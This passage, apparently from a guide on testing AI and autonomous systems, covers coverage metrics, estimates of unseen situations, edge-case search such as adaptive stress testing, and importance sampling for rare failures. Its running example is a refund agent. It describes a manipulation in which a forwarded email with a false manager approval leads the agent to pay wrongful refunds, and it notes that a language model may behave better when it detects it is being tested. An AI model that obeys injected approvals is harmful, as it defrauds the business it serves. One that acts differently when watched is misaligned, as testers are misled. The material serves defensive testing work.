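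Some of the reductions are better justified than others. The altitude limit follows from how fast the aircraft can move. Excluding cases where the aircraft are moving apart is harder to justify, because wrong advice could turn one back towards the other, and the tests should find such advice. The largest cut, of 99.7%, came from giving two variables one bin each. The written domain allows the other aircraft to climb or descend, but it never did in these scenarios. The data cover at most about 0.1% of the original 55 million combinations. A verifier should therefore ask for the score before and after each reduction, and the reason for each reduction.

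The case study also left out the weighting by criticality and treated every part of a parameter's range as equally critical, although the researchers suggest that finer time bins would make sense where a pilot still has time to react. Their method also needs parameters with a natural order, such as rainfall or altitude. The refund agent's tasks have no such order, so the retailer would have to count them as separate categories.

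### The domain as a probability distribution

Covering every combination equally does not show how often a system will fail in use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of software that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will correctly measure an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will correctly measure 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%.

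Wiesbrock addresses this problem by attaching probabilities to the written domain. Engineers start with an ontology, a structured list of the things in the domain, their properties and their relations. They use it to divide the domain into classes of situations, and they assign each class a probability. If 3/7 of the animals are dogs and 1/3 of the dogs are black, the probability that an animal is a black dog is 3/7 × 1/3 = 1/7.

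Writing down a probability for every class is impractical in a large domain. With ten attributes of four values each, it would take over a million numbers. Wiesbrock instead asks engineers for the overall share of each value, which takes only 40 numbers, and for simple rules about how attributes depend on each other, such as that high-speed railway lines have gentler curves than regional ones. Software then computes a joint distribution that fits the shares and the rules, and draws test cases from it at random, so situations appear in the tests about as often as they would in use.

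Wiesbrock proposes that engineers divide the domain into classes until the system is about equally likely to fail on any case within a class. He admits that this is hardly possible to do systematically, and recommends dividing the domain as finely as is practical.

Engineers can also use the distribution to correct the results of existing tests. They sort the tests into classes, calculate the failure rate in each, and average the rates, weighting each by its class's share of real use. Both testers of the pet software would then get about 90.7%. This works only if the tests include every class that makes up a non-negligible share of real use. If a common class has only a few tests, the result will depend heavily on them.

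Wiesbrock demonstrates the approach on a simplified railway with tracks, signals, weather and road crossings. Several of the distributions are assumptions, and the model does not account for drivers usually slowing down near a crossing. The approach has yet to be tried in detail on a particular AI system or compared with conventional methods. Until then, a verifier should treat the probabilities as claims that need evidence.

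Stefani and colleagues, in their paper on coverage-driven verification, propose an order in which to look for that evidence: real-world data, then reference simulations, then assumptions based on physics, and finally expert knowledge or existing standards. They compare the test data with the target distribution, one parameter at a time, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P × ln(P ÷ Q)

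P is a bin's share of the target distribution, and Q is its share of the tests. D is zero if the two distributions match. The researchers call a value below 0.05 excellent and a value of 0.5 or more a fail, though these are their own guidelines and not regulatory limits. For a bin with no tests, they set Q to one in a million, since the formula would otherwise give infinity.

### Weighting by frequency and by severity

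A test set that closely matches real traffic can still leave out the most harmful situations. Manipulation makes up 0.1% of the retailer's traffic but causes about 72% of the wrongful refunds. A test set that matches the traffic but replaces the manipulation with ordinary requests has a divergence of about 0.006, which counts as excellent. A set with 50% ordinary requests, 30% disputed orders and 20% manipulation has a divergence of about 0.57 and fails, though it reveals the agent's main weakness much better.

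The next step in Stefani and colleagues' method checks for untested combinations, so it would reveal the missing manipulation. The retailer can also keep the second test set and use Wiesbrock's weights to convert its results into an overall failure rate. The retailer can then focus its tests on harmful situations without distorting the estimate for ordinary use.

Frequency-weighted coverage is the share of real use that falls into tested classes. To weight by severity as well, the tester multiplies each class's frequency by the harm a failure there would cause. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) uses weights of this kind to measure how much of a system's use is supported by too little data.

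Suppose that in 0.1% of conversations a customer reports a dangerous product, such as a heater that gives off smoke, and that a wrong answer there would do 1,000 times as much harm as a mistake elsewhere. Tests that cover everything except these reports have a frequency-weighted coverage of 99.9%. With severity included, the coverage is

0.999 × 1 ÷ (0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 1,000) ≈ 50%

Testers have to judge severity by analyzing what could go wrong, because they do not yet know how often the agent will fail. If they give low weight to every situation that has caused no trouble so far, they will overlook harms that have not had time to occur.

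An average can also hide a high failure rate for one group of people. Wiesbrock imagines a train that may fail to detect at most one in 100 million people on the tracks. It misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and one in 50 million people with dark skin. If the groups are of equal size, the average is almost exactly at the limit, although the train is 200 times as likely to miss a person with dark skin. He therefore proposes testing each group against the requirement separately, using the distribution of conditions for that group.

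### Estimating the share of unseen situations

All of these scores depend on a list of situations. Evaluators can estimate how much traffic the list leaves out using the number of situation types that appear exactly once in the logs. This method comes from Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma codes and I. J. Good's 1953 paper.

A conversation that is the only one of its type in a log is new compared with the rest of the log. The share of such conversations therefore indicates how likely the next conversation is to be of a new type.

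The algebra confirms this. Let pᵢ be the probability that a conversation belongs to type i, and let n be the number of logged conversations. The log misses type i with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected share of future traffic that belongs to unseen types is

U(n) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

Type i appears exactly once with probability n × pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all types gives the expected number of types that appear once. Dividing by n gives

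Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ = U(n − 1)

The Good–Turing estimate of the unseen share is f₁ ÷ n, where f₁ is the number of types that appear once in the log and n is the number of conversations. Its expected value equals the expected unseen share after n − 1 conversations, which is almost the same as after n when the log is long. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's bias falls in proportion to 1/n.

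If 120 situation types appear exactly once in the retailer's 50,000 logged conversations, the estimated share of future conversations belonging to types not in the log is 120 ÷ 50,000 = 0.24%. That would be about 2,400 of the next million conversations. They may include fewer than 2,400 new types, because a type can occur more than once.

If another 60 types appear exactly twice, the usual large-sample formula gives the estimate a standard error of √(120 + 2 × 60) ÷ 50,000, or about 0.03 percentage points. A 95% interval would run from about 0.18% to 0.30%, or 1,800 to 3,000 conversations in a million.

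The calculation relies on several assumptions:

- **Stable traffic:** each type stays about as common as it was in the log. A new product, a holiday season or a trick that spreads online can break this assumption.
- **Independent conversations:** one conversation does not make another of the same type more likely. If a single fraudster sends 50 similar messages, they reveal less than 50 unrelated ones.
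- **Consistent sorting:** the same conversation always goes into the same type, whoever sorts it.
- **The same source:** the estimate applies only to the traffic that the log represents. A log from the website cannot show what telephone customers will ask.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these statistics to fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs to find faults in software. In one trial, a fuzzer tested an image-processing program with 973 million inputs over a week. It found 5,392 different paths through the program, and a related formula estimated that it could ever find 5,408 in total. Across six programs, the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved with more testing.

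The trial also showed how changing probabilities can make a forecast inaccurate. The fuzzer adapts its inputs to what it has already found. After ten minutes, Böhme's method predicted that the tests would have run 71.7% of the program's statements by minute 15, but they had run 83.3%. People who manipulate a refund agent adapt too, so a log of last month's attempts may not predict next month's well.

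The number of types also depends on how finely the retailer sorts the conversations. If it sorted only by language, every type would appear many times and the estimate would be zero. If it counted every different wording as a type, almost every conversation would be unique and the estimate would be close to 100%. Pal and colleagues saw this effect in data from wearable motion sensors. Sorting by activity gave 14 types, and adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement raised this to 78, which left less data for each.

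With even finer sorting, Pal and colleagues report that about 95% of use falls into types with fewer than five examples. They found about the same share among 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, but so few admissions spread over so many codes would leave most codes with little data anyway. They also took each type's probability from its share of the sample, which gives unseen types a probability of zero. Their 95% therefore measures how much use falls into types with few examples and is not a Good–Turing estimate of unseen situations. A retailer should fix its sorting rules before seeing the result, and report how the estimate changes with coarser and finer types.

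Even with sensibly chosen types, an estimate of zero for the unseen share does not prove that the log contains every type. A type that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably be absent from the log. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no estimator of the unseen share is reliable for every possible distribution.

An unseen situation is also different from a failure, since the agent may handle most of the 2,400 new conversations correctly and still make mistakes in familiar ones. Böhme shows that if a test campaign has found no errors, the estimate can serve as an upper limit on the share of inputs that cause errors. His argument requires that inputs of the same type either all fail or all pass. A language model can answer one disputed order correctly and the next one wrongly, so the limit does not hold for the refund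 agent.

### How a high score can mislead

A coverage score measures only how well the tests cover the attributes somebody chose. The retailer could test every combination of language, task and refund size and still miss that the agent obeys instructions hidden in a forwarded email, because nobody chose "contains forwarded text" as an attribute. Stefani and colleagues note a related limit of their own score, which covers the system's inputs but not its internal representations of them. Two inputs that look alike to an engineer may have very different internal representations.

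Wide bins raise the score without any new tests. If the VerticalCAS researchers had used ten bins for altitude, four for vertical speed and six for time, they would have had only 240 combinations before the constraints, and the same 1.97 million states would have covered a much larger share of them. A bin also counts as covered after a single test. If the system fails in 1% of the situations within a bin, one random test has a 1% chance of revealing this, and a 95% chance takes about 300 tests. Testers therefore have to search for edge cases inside the regions they have covered.

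A weak pass criterion misses failures even when the tests trigger them. If a test of the refund agent checks that its reply is polite and in the customer's language, but not whether it called the refund tool, the agent can pay a wrongful refund in every test and still pass. A driving test that checks only for collisions will pass a car that misses a cyclist by a few centimetres. Before accepting a coverage score, a verifier can plant known faults in the system and check whether the tests detect them.

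A simulator may also omit the cause of a failure. If simulated rain reduces visibility but never leaves drops on the camera lens, a tester can cover every level of rainfall and learn nothing about wet lenses. Tests of the refund agent have the same problem if the simulated customers never lie. *WM-Cov* includes a category for whether a simulated run is valid as evidence, but testers still need to know what a valid run would look like. To learn this for the lens, they have to drive a real car through rain and compare its camera images with the simulated ones.

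## Searching for edge cases

Testers search for edge cases to find failures that can remain despite a high coverage score. ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that road vehicles cause without any equipment fault, sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) explains that a search turns unknown hazardous scenarios into known ones, which engineers can then make safe.

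The methods differ in what testers must have before they start:

| Method | What it needs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | A description of the system, and experts' time | Failures the experts cannot imagine |
| Boundary tests | A written domain with measurable limits | Failures far from any limit |
| Mining of logs and incidents | Records of real use | Events that have not happened yet |
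| Optimisation | A simulator and a score for how close each run came to failure | Causes the simulator leaves out |
| Adversarial testing | Access to the system, and people or models who try to break it | Failures that occur by accident |

### Hazard analysis and boundary tests

Experts can analyse hazards before the system exists. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they list the losses to prevent and the system's control actions. For each action, they ask when it would be unsafe to take it, omit it, take it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late. The retailer's agent has one especially risky action, issuing a refund. Asking about timing might reveal a case where the payment system is slow to reply, so the agent treats the refund as failed and issues it again. A tester who looked only for suspicious customers would miss this case, because the customer is honest and the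 request is worded normally.

STPA can generate many scenarios, but only a small portion are edge cases, according to Hodge and colleagues. STPA also provides no evidence that the system fails in any of these scenarios. It is mainly useful for giving testers a list of cases to try.

In a boundary test, the tester takes a limit from the written domain and tries values just inside, on and just beyond it. The retailer requires approval for refunds above $50, so the agent should pay $49.99 and $50.00 without approval but wait for staff at $50.01. Tests beyond the limit check the exit behaviour, which ordinary tests rarely trigger.

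The point where the system starts to fail may differ from the written limit. Suppose a car's domain permits rainfall of up to 0.25 centimetres an hour. If the car passes at 0 and fails at 0.25, the tester can try 0.125 and keep halving the interval to find where failures begin. This works only if performance steadily worsens as rainfall increases, but a learned system may behave less regularly. In Koopman's example, a car trained on dry roads and in rain drives on a road that is still damp after the rain has stopped. It might treat the road as entirely dry or entirely wet. Tests at the two extremes would miss this, so testers also need to try values between the clusters of training data.

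*Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (2022) recommends collecting cases that are clearly inside the domain, clearly outside it and on the borderline, to check the written limits for contradictions. It also gives the component that estimates a model's uncertainty a wider domain than the model itself. A monitor that detects domain exits likewise has to work in conditions where the main system does not, so testers need to try it there too.

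### Logs and past incidents

Once a system is in use, testers can search its logs for signs of trouble, such as hard braking, complaints, or refunds that staff later reversed. Hodge and colleagues describe two methods that automate some of this work. One builds simulated scenarios from crash reports and road diagrams. The other, SERA, finds patterns of failure in performance logs and retrieves similar scenarios from a database.

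Testers can build many tests from each event. If a customer got a wrongful refund by forwarding an email with a false approval from a manager, the retailer can repeat the trick in Spanish, with a smaller sum, or with the approval in an earlier message. These variants show whether a repair has removed the cause or only blocked one example. Koopman warns that training on a known edge case may not fix it. He cites a *Wired* article from March 2026 about a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses.

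Logs cannot contain events that have not happened yet. Koopman argues that aviation would never have become as safe as it is if engineers had waited for planes to crash before fixing problems.

### Adaptive stress testing

Testers can use a simulator to create events that have never happened, but finding any failure at all is not enough, because another car can almost always swerve in front of the system too late for anyone to avoid it. Adaptive stress testing therefore searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. Researchers introduced the method in 2015 for aircraft, and *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) explains it in full.

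The study tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It defined failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. At each one-second step, the simulator drew the pilots' manoeuvres from a statistical model based on radar data, except where the pilots were following an instruction from ACAS X. These random manoeuvres were the disturbances that the search could choose.

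Each simulated encounter receives a score:

score = Σ ln(p) + final reward

Here p is the probability of the disturbance at each step, or the probability density for a continuous quantity such as a turn rate. The final reward is a fixed number, zero or more, if the encounter ends in a near collision, and −d otherwise, where d is the smallest distance between the aircraft. The gap between these rewards has to be large enough that any failure scores better than any safe encounter. Among safe encounters, closer ones tend to score higher, which guides the search towards failure.

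Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose one path to a near collision needs a single manoeuvre with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and another needs three manoeuvres, each with a probability of 1 in 10. All else being equal, the first path scores ln(0.0001) = −9.2 and the second scores 3 × ln(0.1) = −6.9. The search ranks the second path higher because it is ten times as probable.

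The researchers received ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state they could not read or save. They therefore made the search choose seeds, which are numbers that fix the output of the simulator's random number generator. Replaying the same seeds from the start always leads to the same situation. The search builds a tree of these situations as follows:

1. Reset the encounter to its starting positions.
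2. At a situation already in the tree, either try a new seed or reuse an earlier one. The search adds a new seed only if it has tried fewer than k × N^α there, where N is the number of visits. With the researchers' settings of k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, the limit after 100 visits is about 25 seeds.
3. When reusing a seed, choose the one with the highest value of Q + c × √(ln N ÷ n). Q is the average score that has followed from this seed, n is the number of times the search has chosen it, and c is a constant.
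4. On reaching a situation that is not in the tree, add it, and then choose seeds at random until the encounter ends.
5. Calculate the score, update Q for each seed on the path through the tree, and save the path if it is the best so far.
6. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

The second term in step 3 keeps the search from settling too early on a seed that did well at first. With c = 100 and 100 visits, a seed tried 50 times gets a bonus of about 30, while one tried twice gets about 152.

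Lee and colleagues ran 2,000 rounds with two aircraft from each of 100 starting positions, and found near collisions from 18 of the positions. Plain random simulation found none in the same computing time. With three aircraft and 1,000 rounds, they found near collisions from 25 of 100 starting positions. Some of these near collisions revealed a design flaw. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, and all three could receive conflicting messages, so none moved out of the way. The developers already knew about the flaw and were working on it.

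Other failures were less realistic than their scores indicated. Some required a pilot to accelerate suddenly towards another aircraft. Real pilots would usually have received an earlier traffic alert, but the simulator did not model the effect of these alerts.

### Later work on adaptive stress testing

Researchers soon applied the method to cars. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards, was more efficient than tree search and found failures that were more likely to occur.

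Rewarding probable disturbances may also teach the search to choose only ordinary actions and never reach a failure, as Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*. They instead use Go-Explore, which returns to situations it has already reached and explores further from there. In a simulated pedestrian crossing, it found failures without using the distance between car and pedestrian as a guide, in scenarios that other reinforcement learning methods could not solve.

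Researchers have more recently tried to make the search reusable. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) trained a network to steer several ships towards a vessel with a collision-avoidance system. They gave the network a memory of earlier observations because the internal state of some parts of the simulator is hidden, and used a score that penalises abrupt course changes. They report that the network works across different encounters and against another version of the collision-avoidance system. If so, developers would not have to start a new search after every update.

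A search can also waste effort on near-copies of one failure. *Dynasto* (2026) looks for varied and plausible failures of automated driving. It uses reinforcement learning for the other vehicles' behaviour and an evolutionary search over their starting conditions.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) note in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that adaptive stress testing needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario and can settle on a failure that is more probable than similar ones but not the most probable overall. The probability model is especially problematic for adversarial cases. A model can describe how often pilots turn left, but a fraudster chooses an improbable sentence because it works and then reuses it, so the sentence's rarity in ordinary use doesn't show how often the system will face it.

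### Tests that language models write or choose

People are good at inventing tricks, but their time is expensive, and language models can produce many more cases. Some recent methods combine language models with the search techniques above. According to *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026), researchers have used adaptive stress testing to search for prompt changes that make language-model planners fail. *ProbeLLM* (2026) uses tree search to find questions that a language model answers wrongly, focusing on questions that lead to more failures or that it has explored less.

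Hodge and colleagues tested a simulated robot that has to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles. One language model writes layouts of the room, a second criticises them, and the first revises them. Each layout then runs 50 times, since the robot's choices are partly random. If the robot succeeds in 45 runs or fewer, collides more than 24 times in total, or visits less than 75% of the tiles on average, the first model writes a similar layout. Otherwise, it writes a different kind of layout. Both models and the simulator run on one laptop, which keeps the developer's safety data private.

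The researchers compared this method with two kinds of random layout, using 512 layouts and 25,600 runs for each method. The robot completed 82.0% of the runs with one to ten random obstacles and 79.6% with five to ten. In the language models' layouts, it succeeded less often and collided with more obstacles. In the layout with the lowest reward, obstacles crowded the robot's starting point, and the robot had 89 collisions and 15 timeouts in 50 runs.

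The comparison does not show how much the models' arrangement of obstacles and tiles contributed, because they usually used ten obstacles and 20 tiles, the maximum allowed, while the random methods often used fewer. Random layouts with the same numbers would have been a fairer baseline. Some of the models' layouts also exceeded the ten-obstacle limit, so any failures in them were outside the robot's domain. The random layouts covered the room more evenly, and Hodge and colleagues recommend using both methods.

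*AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) adds a statistical model of the search results so far. A language model picks a test condition by choosing one keyword from each of several categories, such as "fog" for weather and "twilight" for time of day. After each test, the software updates the statistical model, which consists of one Gaussian process per category. The Gaussian processes predict how likely failure is under each condition and how uncertain that prediction is. Uncertainty is low near conditions already tested and high elsewhere. In a set fraction of steps, such as 10%, the software uses the Gaussian processes instead of the language model to pick the next test.

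Researchers tested the search method on AirTrack, a camera system that detects other aircraft, using 1,440 combinations of time, cloud, background, season and weather. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated the scenery, and the researchers added recorded aircraft tracks. The search found failures faster than a version whose override picked at random, and found many more than a version without an override. Letting the language model consult the Gaussian processes itself worked significantly worse, partly because the model could repeat tests.

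Martin and colleagues say that any use of the override guarantees coverage of all combinations, but they describe its rule in two ways. In one description, the override picks the condition most likely to cause a failure, and in the other it picks the most uncertain condition. The first rule could keep returning to the same group of failures, so it does not guarantee coverage.

### What to record for each failure

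Developers can repair a failure and assessors can weigh it only if the testers describe it well. A record for the refund agent, with invented figures, might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Situation | A customer disputes a $40 order in Spanish and forwards an email with a false approval |
| Position relative to the domain | Inside: the customer is logged in, and the language, task and sum are permitted |
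| Distance from ordinary conditions | No forwarded approval appears in 50,000 logged conversations |
| Reproducibility | Wrongful refund in 7 of 50 repeats |
| Severity | $40 per refund, and up to $120 in 30 days before staff have to approve more |

Testers should record whether a case resembles the training data separately from whether it falls inside the domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that parts of a domain can lie outside the region a model has learned. The tile-visiting robot, for example, trained with obstacles of size 1, but its test domain allowed sizes up to 3. Failures with larger obstacles would call for more training or a narrower domain. If a failure happens outside the domain, testers should ask why the system did not detect that it had left.

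Testers who have a model of ordinary use can measure how far a case is from ordinary conditions. For a pedestrian crossing, Koren and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case is from the average relative to the usual spread. If pedestrians walk at 1.4 metres per second on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, a speed of 2.0 is three standard deviations away. The scores in adaptive stress testing serve a similar purpose but are easy to misread. Lee and colleagues give one near collision a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. This is only a relative measure under their model, so it does not show how often the event will occur per flight.

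Reproducing a failure requires the system's version, the exact input and, in a simulator, the random seeds. If the system can respond differently to the same input, the record should also include the number of repeats. Seven failures in 50 repeats, for example, are compatible with a true failure rate from about 7% to 26%. Adaptive stress testing treats all failures as equally bad, so severity may need a separate judgement.

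### Why a count of failures is not a failure rate

The 18 near collisions in 100 searches are not an estimate of how often ACAS X fails, because each search made up to 2,000 attempts to cause a failure, from a starting position that the researchers had drawn from encounters likely to lead to one. In ordinary simulations of nearly 6 million encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of about 1 in 5,700, about a thousandth of the rate in the searches.

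The count also depends on what the testers treat as one failure. Lee and colleagues looked for encounters in which ACAS X failed and its predecessor, TCAS, did not, and then for the reverse. They found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed, from 10 starting positions, and 39 on which only TCAS failed, from 22 starting positions. TCAS had 39% more of these failures counted by path, and 120% more counted by starting position. In the ordinary simulations, TCAS's near-collision probability was 25% higher. All three comparisons favour ACAS X, but only the last estimates how much the risk differs. To convert the failures they find into frequencies, testers need to know how often each situation occurs in use.

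A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues found no near collision from 82 of the starting positions, and could not tell whether failure was impossible there or the search had missed it. A language model may behave better if it detects that it is being tested.

Testers can roughly gauge how good a search is by planting known faults. Suppose someone outside the search team puts 20 faults into a copy of the refund agent, such as ignoring the return deadline when a customer pays by gift card. The team, which does not know what the faults are, finds 12 of them (60%) and nine real ones. If real faults are equally hard to find, there are about 9 ÷ 0.6 = 15 real faults, and the team has missed about six.

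With only 20 planted faults, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, so the total could be roughly 11 to 23. Even a search that finds all 20 could, at 95% confidence, miss up to 14% of similar faults. The planted faults also need to vary, because a high detection rate for faults that each depend on a single obvious condition is little evidence that the search would find faults that appear only when three conditions combine or after a long conversation.

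Martin and colleagues did a form of this check with coloured digits. They trained image classifiers with 10 of the 100 possible pairs of digit and colour left out, either every 7, everything in cyan, or ten random pairs, and then used AutoODD to search for the gaps. The search did much better when the missing pairs shared a digit or a colour than when they were random, so it is better at finding patterns than isolated faults. Some of the random gaps may not have been faults at all, because a classifier trained on red 7s and cyan 3s might still recognise a cyan 7. Testers should confirm that each planted fault causes a failure before counting it as missed.

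### When rare situations dominate the risk

Koopman expects a heavy tail of rare events on the road, so he thinks developers cannot catch them all. Suppose there are 100,000 kinds of dangerous situation, and a car meets each kind once every 100 million miles on average. It would then meet a dangerous situation every 1,000 miles on average. If engineers found and fixed 1,000 of those kinds, the average distance between the remaining ones would rise only to about 1,010 miles.

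The most probable failure is a poor guide to total risk. Koren and colleagues note that its probability is an upper limit on the probability of each other failure, provided the search has found the most probable one. It does not limit their combined probability. A million separate paths to failure, each with a probability of one in a billion, together have a probability of one in a thousand.

Koopman does not measure how heavy this tail is, and a system may handle many of the rare situations. But his argument means developers cannot assume the total risk is low just because each known edge case is rare.

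He objects to companies that call an incident a rare edge case as if that made it unimportant. He thinks every edge case needs an immediate response to limit the risk and an engineering response afterwards. The immediate response can be general enough to work in situations nobody foresaw. A robotaxi can call a remote assistant for help, though it has to detect that it needs help, and the assistant has to understand the scene in time. The refund agent's payment limit works even against tricks no tester thought of.

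Some mitigations have risks or drawbacks of their own. Lee and colleagues point out that ACAS X could warn pilots earlier in case another aircraft suddenly turned towards them, but this would produce more alerts in ordinary flight. Its designers might reasonably decide against earlier warnings, but to justify that decision they would need to estimate how often such turns occur, how much harm they cause and how serious the drawbacks of extra alerts would be.

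## Estimating how often rare failures will occur in use

The most direct way to estimate how often a system will fail is to draw cases at random from real use and count the failures. This works well for common failures, but measuring rare ones requires a very large sample.

### Plain sampling

Suppose a system fails with the same probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance that every trial passes is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean run, the tester can rule out any p that would have made such a run very unlikely. With 5% as the cut-off, the largest p that remains is the solution of

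(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If testers see no failures in n conversations, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. To show that a refund agent fails in fewer than one in a million conversations, they therefore need about 3 million conversations without a failure. At one minute each, run one after another, these would take 5.7 years. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 4.7 million conversations.

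A good system can also fail this test. An agent with a true failure rate of one in 10 million, a tenth of the target, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3 million conversations. Estimating a failure rate takes even more trials than putting an upper bound on it. The standard error falls to about 10% of the estimate only after 100 failures, which takes about 100 million trials if the rate is one in a million.

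*Simulating the Unseen* (2025), a paper on crash prediction, puts the probability of a crash at any single time step between one in a billion and one in a million. Showing that the probability is below one in a billion would take 3 billion crash-free time steps.

The calculation also assumes the trials are independent. If testers write 1,000 scripts and run each one 3,000 times, they have 3 million conversations but only 1,000 situations. Even if they see no failures, the agent could still fail every time in up to 0.3% of situations like these. The limit applies only to the version tested, so an update restarts the count unless the developer can show that the change does not matter.

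### Importance sampling

Testers can save most of these trials by running more of the cases that are likely to fail and correcting for this afterwards. This is called importance sampling. It works like Wiesbrock's reweighting of test results, but each test gets its own weight:

weight = share of real use ÷ share of tests

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the failed tests' weights, divided by the number of tests. If a case is 500 times as common in the tests as in real use, each of its failures has a weight of 1/500, so on average the case contributes as much to the estimate as it would if the tests were sampled at random from real use.

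Suppose the retailer runs 10,000 tests of its agent, half of them manipulation attempts, and 50 of these end in a wrongful refund.

| Kind of conversation | Tests | Share of real traffic | Weight of each test | Failures | Estimated wrongful refunds per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | 5,000 | 0.1% | 0.002 | 50 | 10 |
| Everything else | 5,000 | 99.9% | 1.998 | 0 | 0 |

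The raw failure rate of 0.5% reflects only the testers' choice of cases. Weighting the 50 failures by 0.002 gives an estimate of 50 × 0.002 ÷ 10,000, or 10 failures per million conversations. Plain sampling would have needed about 5 million conversations to find 50 such failures.

If manipulation actually makes up 1% of traffic, the weight of each manipulation test rises to 0.02, and the same 50 failures give an estimate of 100 per million. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how well the retailer knows its traffic.

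The zero in the second row is also very uncertain. By the 3 ÷ n rule, 5,000 clean tests are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.06%, or about 600 wrongful refunds per million conversations. In the earlier invented figures, ordinary requests and disputed orders together caused about 3.9 per million, and at that rate 5,000 tests have only a 2% chance of catching one. The retailer would need about 300,000 tests of ordinary traffic to lower this group's limit to 10 per million.

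### Large weights

Importance sampling becomes unreliable when the tests rarely include a case that matters in real use. Suppose 100 in every million real conversations involve a forged courier receipt, and the agent accepts half of them. This trick causes 50 wrongful refunds per million conversations. If the testers use it in only one test in 100,000, each such test gets a weight of 10. About 95% of campaigns of 10,000 tests will record no failure from it. The others will usually record one, which adds 1,000 per million to the estimate. Over many campaigns the average is correct, but a retailer that runs a single campaign will almost certainly get a figure that is too low.

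*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and points out that the estimate can collapse even when the tests produce many more failures than plain sampling would, so a high failure count does not show that the estimate is good.

DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a partial remedy called a defensive mixture. Testers draw some cases from the region where they expect failures and the rest from normal operation. If half come from normal operation, every case is at least half as common in the tests as in real use, so no weight can exceed 2. For the forged receipt, a mixture would raise the chance of recording a failure from about 5% to 22%, and one failure would add only 200 per million to the estimated failure rate. Large overestimates would be less likely, but the testers would still usually miss the trick.

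DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, uses the mixture in a three-stage procedure. Testers first use a statistical model to find roughly where safe behaviour turns into failure. They then concentrate their tests in that region, and finally use the weights to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate at a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. In simulations of adaptive cruise control and a small drone, this gave tighter limits than plain sampling.

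### Accelerated tests of vehicles

Vehicle researchers have used importance sampling to shorten test drives. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated drivers to challenge the vehicle under test. They reported that this made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times more efficient. They also tried the method with a real automated vehicle on test tracks, using augmented reality to add the other traffic.

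*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes how a test environment of this kind works. The researchers begin with a model of natural traffic. At each moment, they calculate how critical each possible manoeuvre by a nearby vehicle is:

criticality = probability that a driver makes the manoeuvre × probability that it leads to a crash

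The researchers then make the critical manoeuvres of one nearby vehicle more likely and leave all the others to drive naturally. They weight each simulated drive by its probability in natural traffic divided by its probability in the altered traffic.

Suppose a neighbouring car has a natural probability of 1 in 10,000 of cutting in at a certain moment, and the testers raise it to 1 in 10. A crash that follows the cut-in has a weight of 0.001. If the car does not cut in, the drive's weight is multiplied by 0.9999 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11. If the testers did this at 100 moments in one drive and the car never cut in, the drive's weight would be multiplied by about 37,000, and a single crash from some other cause would dominate the estimate. Testers should therefore alter behaviour only when it matters. Mcity, a University of Michigan test centre for automated vehicles, says the team trained its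 simulated drivers only on dangerous moments and removed the long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected.

Testers estimate the second factor in the criticality formula, the chance of a crash, from a model of human driving because they do not yet know how the automated vehicle will respond. If the vehicle fails in situations that people find easy, such as passing a mural of a bus, the method does not make those situations more common in the tests. If the tests then include too few of them, the estimated crash rate will be too low.

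### Rare answers from language models

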